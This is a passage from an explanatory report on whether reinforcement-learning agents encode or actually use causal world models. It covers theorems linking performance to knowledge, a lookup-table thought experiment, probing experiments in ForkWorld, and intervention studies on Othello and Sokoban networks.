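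*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses that question more directly, using predictions about what the agent will observe. Its proofs treat each prediction as a bet. Suppose one bet wins 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. An agent that picks the worse bet one time in ten wins 66 percent of the time, about 6 percent less often than it could. A small loss therefore shows that the agent rarely picks the worse bet. But if the odds are 51 to 49, it can pick at random and lose almost nothing, so good performance is evidence of knowledge only when one bet is clearly better than the other.

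From this, Nayebi shows that an agent with incomplete information must remember enough to distinguish histories with clearly different prospects, if its tasks test the difference. This resembles Wentworth's result about the greenhouse controller's note, but Nayebi does not assume perfect decisions or the smallest possible memory. He also requires good performance only on average, which is more realistic than requiring it on every goal.

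He also identifies a limit on the causal knowledge that such tests can reveal. Suppose that a room warms up 70 percent of the time with the heater on and 30 percent of the time with it off. Today the heater was on and the room warmed up. Even an agent that encodes both percentages perfectly can infer from them only that the probability that the room would have warmed up without the heater is between 0 and 43 percent. A more precise answer requires knowledge of what else was affecting the room today, which no goal of this kind tests.

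### A model that nothing uses

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. A device that only looks up answers shows the difference. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With 100 tries for each, k can take 101 values, so the observer has about 200,000 questions to ask. Someone could calculate the right button for each question and store the answers in the device. It would also need 400 entries for getting from each state to every other.

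This device would achieve all those goals as well as any agent could, and an observer could use its answers to recover every probability to within about 0.02. But it never predicts what an action will do. If its owner asked it to reach one state without passing through another, it would have no entry for that goal, even though its answers together contain the information needed to find a route.

The table in the previous section was made for a single goal, so it lost some of the facts about the plant. A table that covers enough goals keeps those facts. The responses of a device with such a table therefore fit the causal facts very closely, but by the standard used throughout this report, its knowledge is built-in and not explicit. The designer or the observer can reconstruct the model, but the device cannot use it.

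No real agent could store answers to every possible goal, because the number of goals grows enormously with their depth. A network that handles goals it has never practised must use a more compact method than looking up answers, and a model would be one such method. This makes a model more plausible, but the theorems do not prove that the network uses one.

An agent may also succeed by using a rule of thumb. In ForkWorld, it could follow the rule "use the action named after the goal, and if you move the wrong way, use the other one from then on". It would always succeed, and would have to remember only whether it had moved the wrong way. The theorems do not rule out such agents, but they imply that an agent whose choices fail to encode the effects of its actions will do badly at some of the goals the theorems cover. An experimenter can therefore check whether an agent relies on a rule of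 thumb by testing it on goals where the rule should fail.

### Looking inside the network

Whether an agent uses a model depends on its internal workings, which researchers often study with a probe, a simple program trained to read some fact from a network's activity. After training the ForkWorld agents, Yamin and colleagues ran 800 episodes and trained a probe to tell from each agent's internal state at the fork whether the agent was in the normal or the swapped version.

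On the agents' first visit, the probe was right 48 percent of the time, no better than chance, because the agents had no evidence yet. After an agent had entered an arm and come back, the probe was right 97 to 100 percent of the time for the three agents that had memory and had not been told the version, and half the time for the agent without memory. Yamin and colleagues had also proved that if two versions of an environment require opposite actions in the same place, an agent that does well in both must have different memories there.

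They also trained a second program to predict the agent's next position from its internal state and its action. They compared its predictions with a baseline that always guessed the most common next position.

| Agent | Error using internal state | Error when guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sees recent positions and actions | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent memory of positions | 0.17 | 0.46 |
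| Recurrent memory of positions and actions | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The remaining errors need not indicate poor memory. Suppose an agent enters the wrong arm in half its episodes and then corrects itself. In two typical episodes it visits the fork three times. On the first visit in each episode it cannot yet know what its action will do, so even a perfect prediction program will be wrong on about one of the three visits. This matches the error of 0.33 for the agent that succeeded most often. The recurrent agents' errors may be lower partly because they returned to the fork more often after learning which version they were in.

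These results show that the agents' internal states contain information about what "up" and "down" do, but not that the agents predict anything. An agent following the rule of thumb would produce the same result, because a record of having moved the wrong way is enough to identify the version. For the agent that sees recent positions and actions, the probe may only be recovering the last move, which is part of the agent's input.

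Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing a network's internal state and seeing how its output changes. Richens and Everitt describe an example from 2022, a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its internal activity encoded the positions of the pieces. When researchers altered that activity as if a piece had changed, the network's predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike any in its training. So the network uses this information to make its predictions. But Richens and colleagues distinguish a record of where the pieces are from a model of how moves change the board.

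They also cite *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (Bush et al., 2025) as evidence that agents trained without a model may still learn to plan. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error. They found that its internal activity encoded moves it had not yet made, and that altering this activity could change its route. This is better evidence of planning than any score, because it shows that the encoded plan affects what the network does. The network's knowledge of what pushing a box does could still be built into how it plans, without any part of the network representing it separately.

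### What would count as explicit knowledge

Researchers use "world model" for all these findings, which makes them look more alike than they are. Zhu notes that some people would say even a policy implicitly contains a world model, and defines the term broadly to cover any learned representation of an environment that helps with prediction or decisions. By that definition, a record of which way "up" moves the agent is a small world model, and the lookup device's answers may be one too.

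If a system succeeds across many goals or many changes, that is good evidence that its behaviour fits the causal facts in detail. This is much more than a thermostat's success shows, but it is still evidence of built-in knowledge. To show explicit knowledge, researchers would also have to find a distinct part of the system that holds a causal fact, and show that changing this part changes what the system does for more than one purpose.

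ForkWorld would be a good place to try this. An experimenter could let an agent discover that it is in the swapped version, then replace the part of its memory that the probe reads with the corresponding part from the normal version. If the agent then acted as if "up" moved it up, both when its goal was the upper arm and when it was the lower one, that part of its memory would hold a fact about what its actions do. That part would work like the switch between two stored tables in the previous section, except that the agent would have learned to set it without help. Everything else the agent relies on, such as the fact that the upper arm leads to the upper goal, might still be built into its weights.
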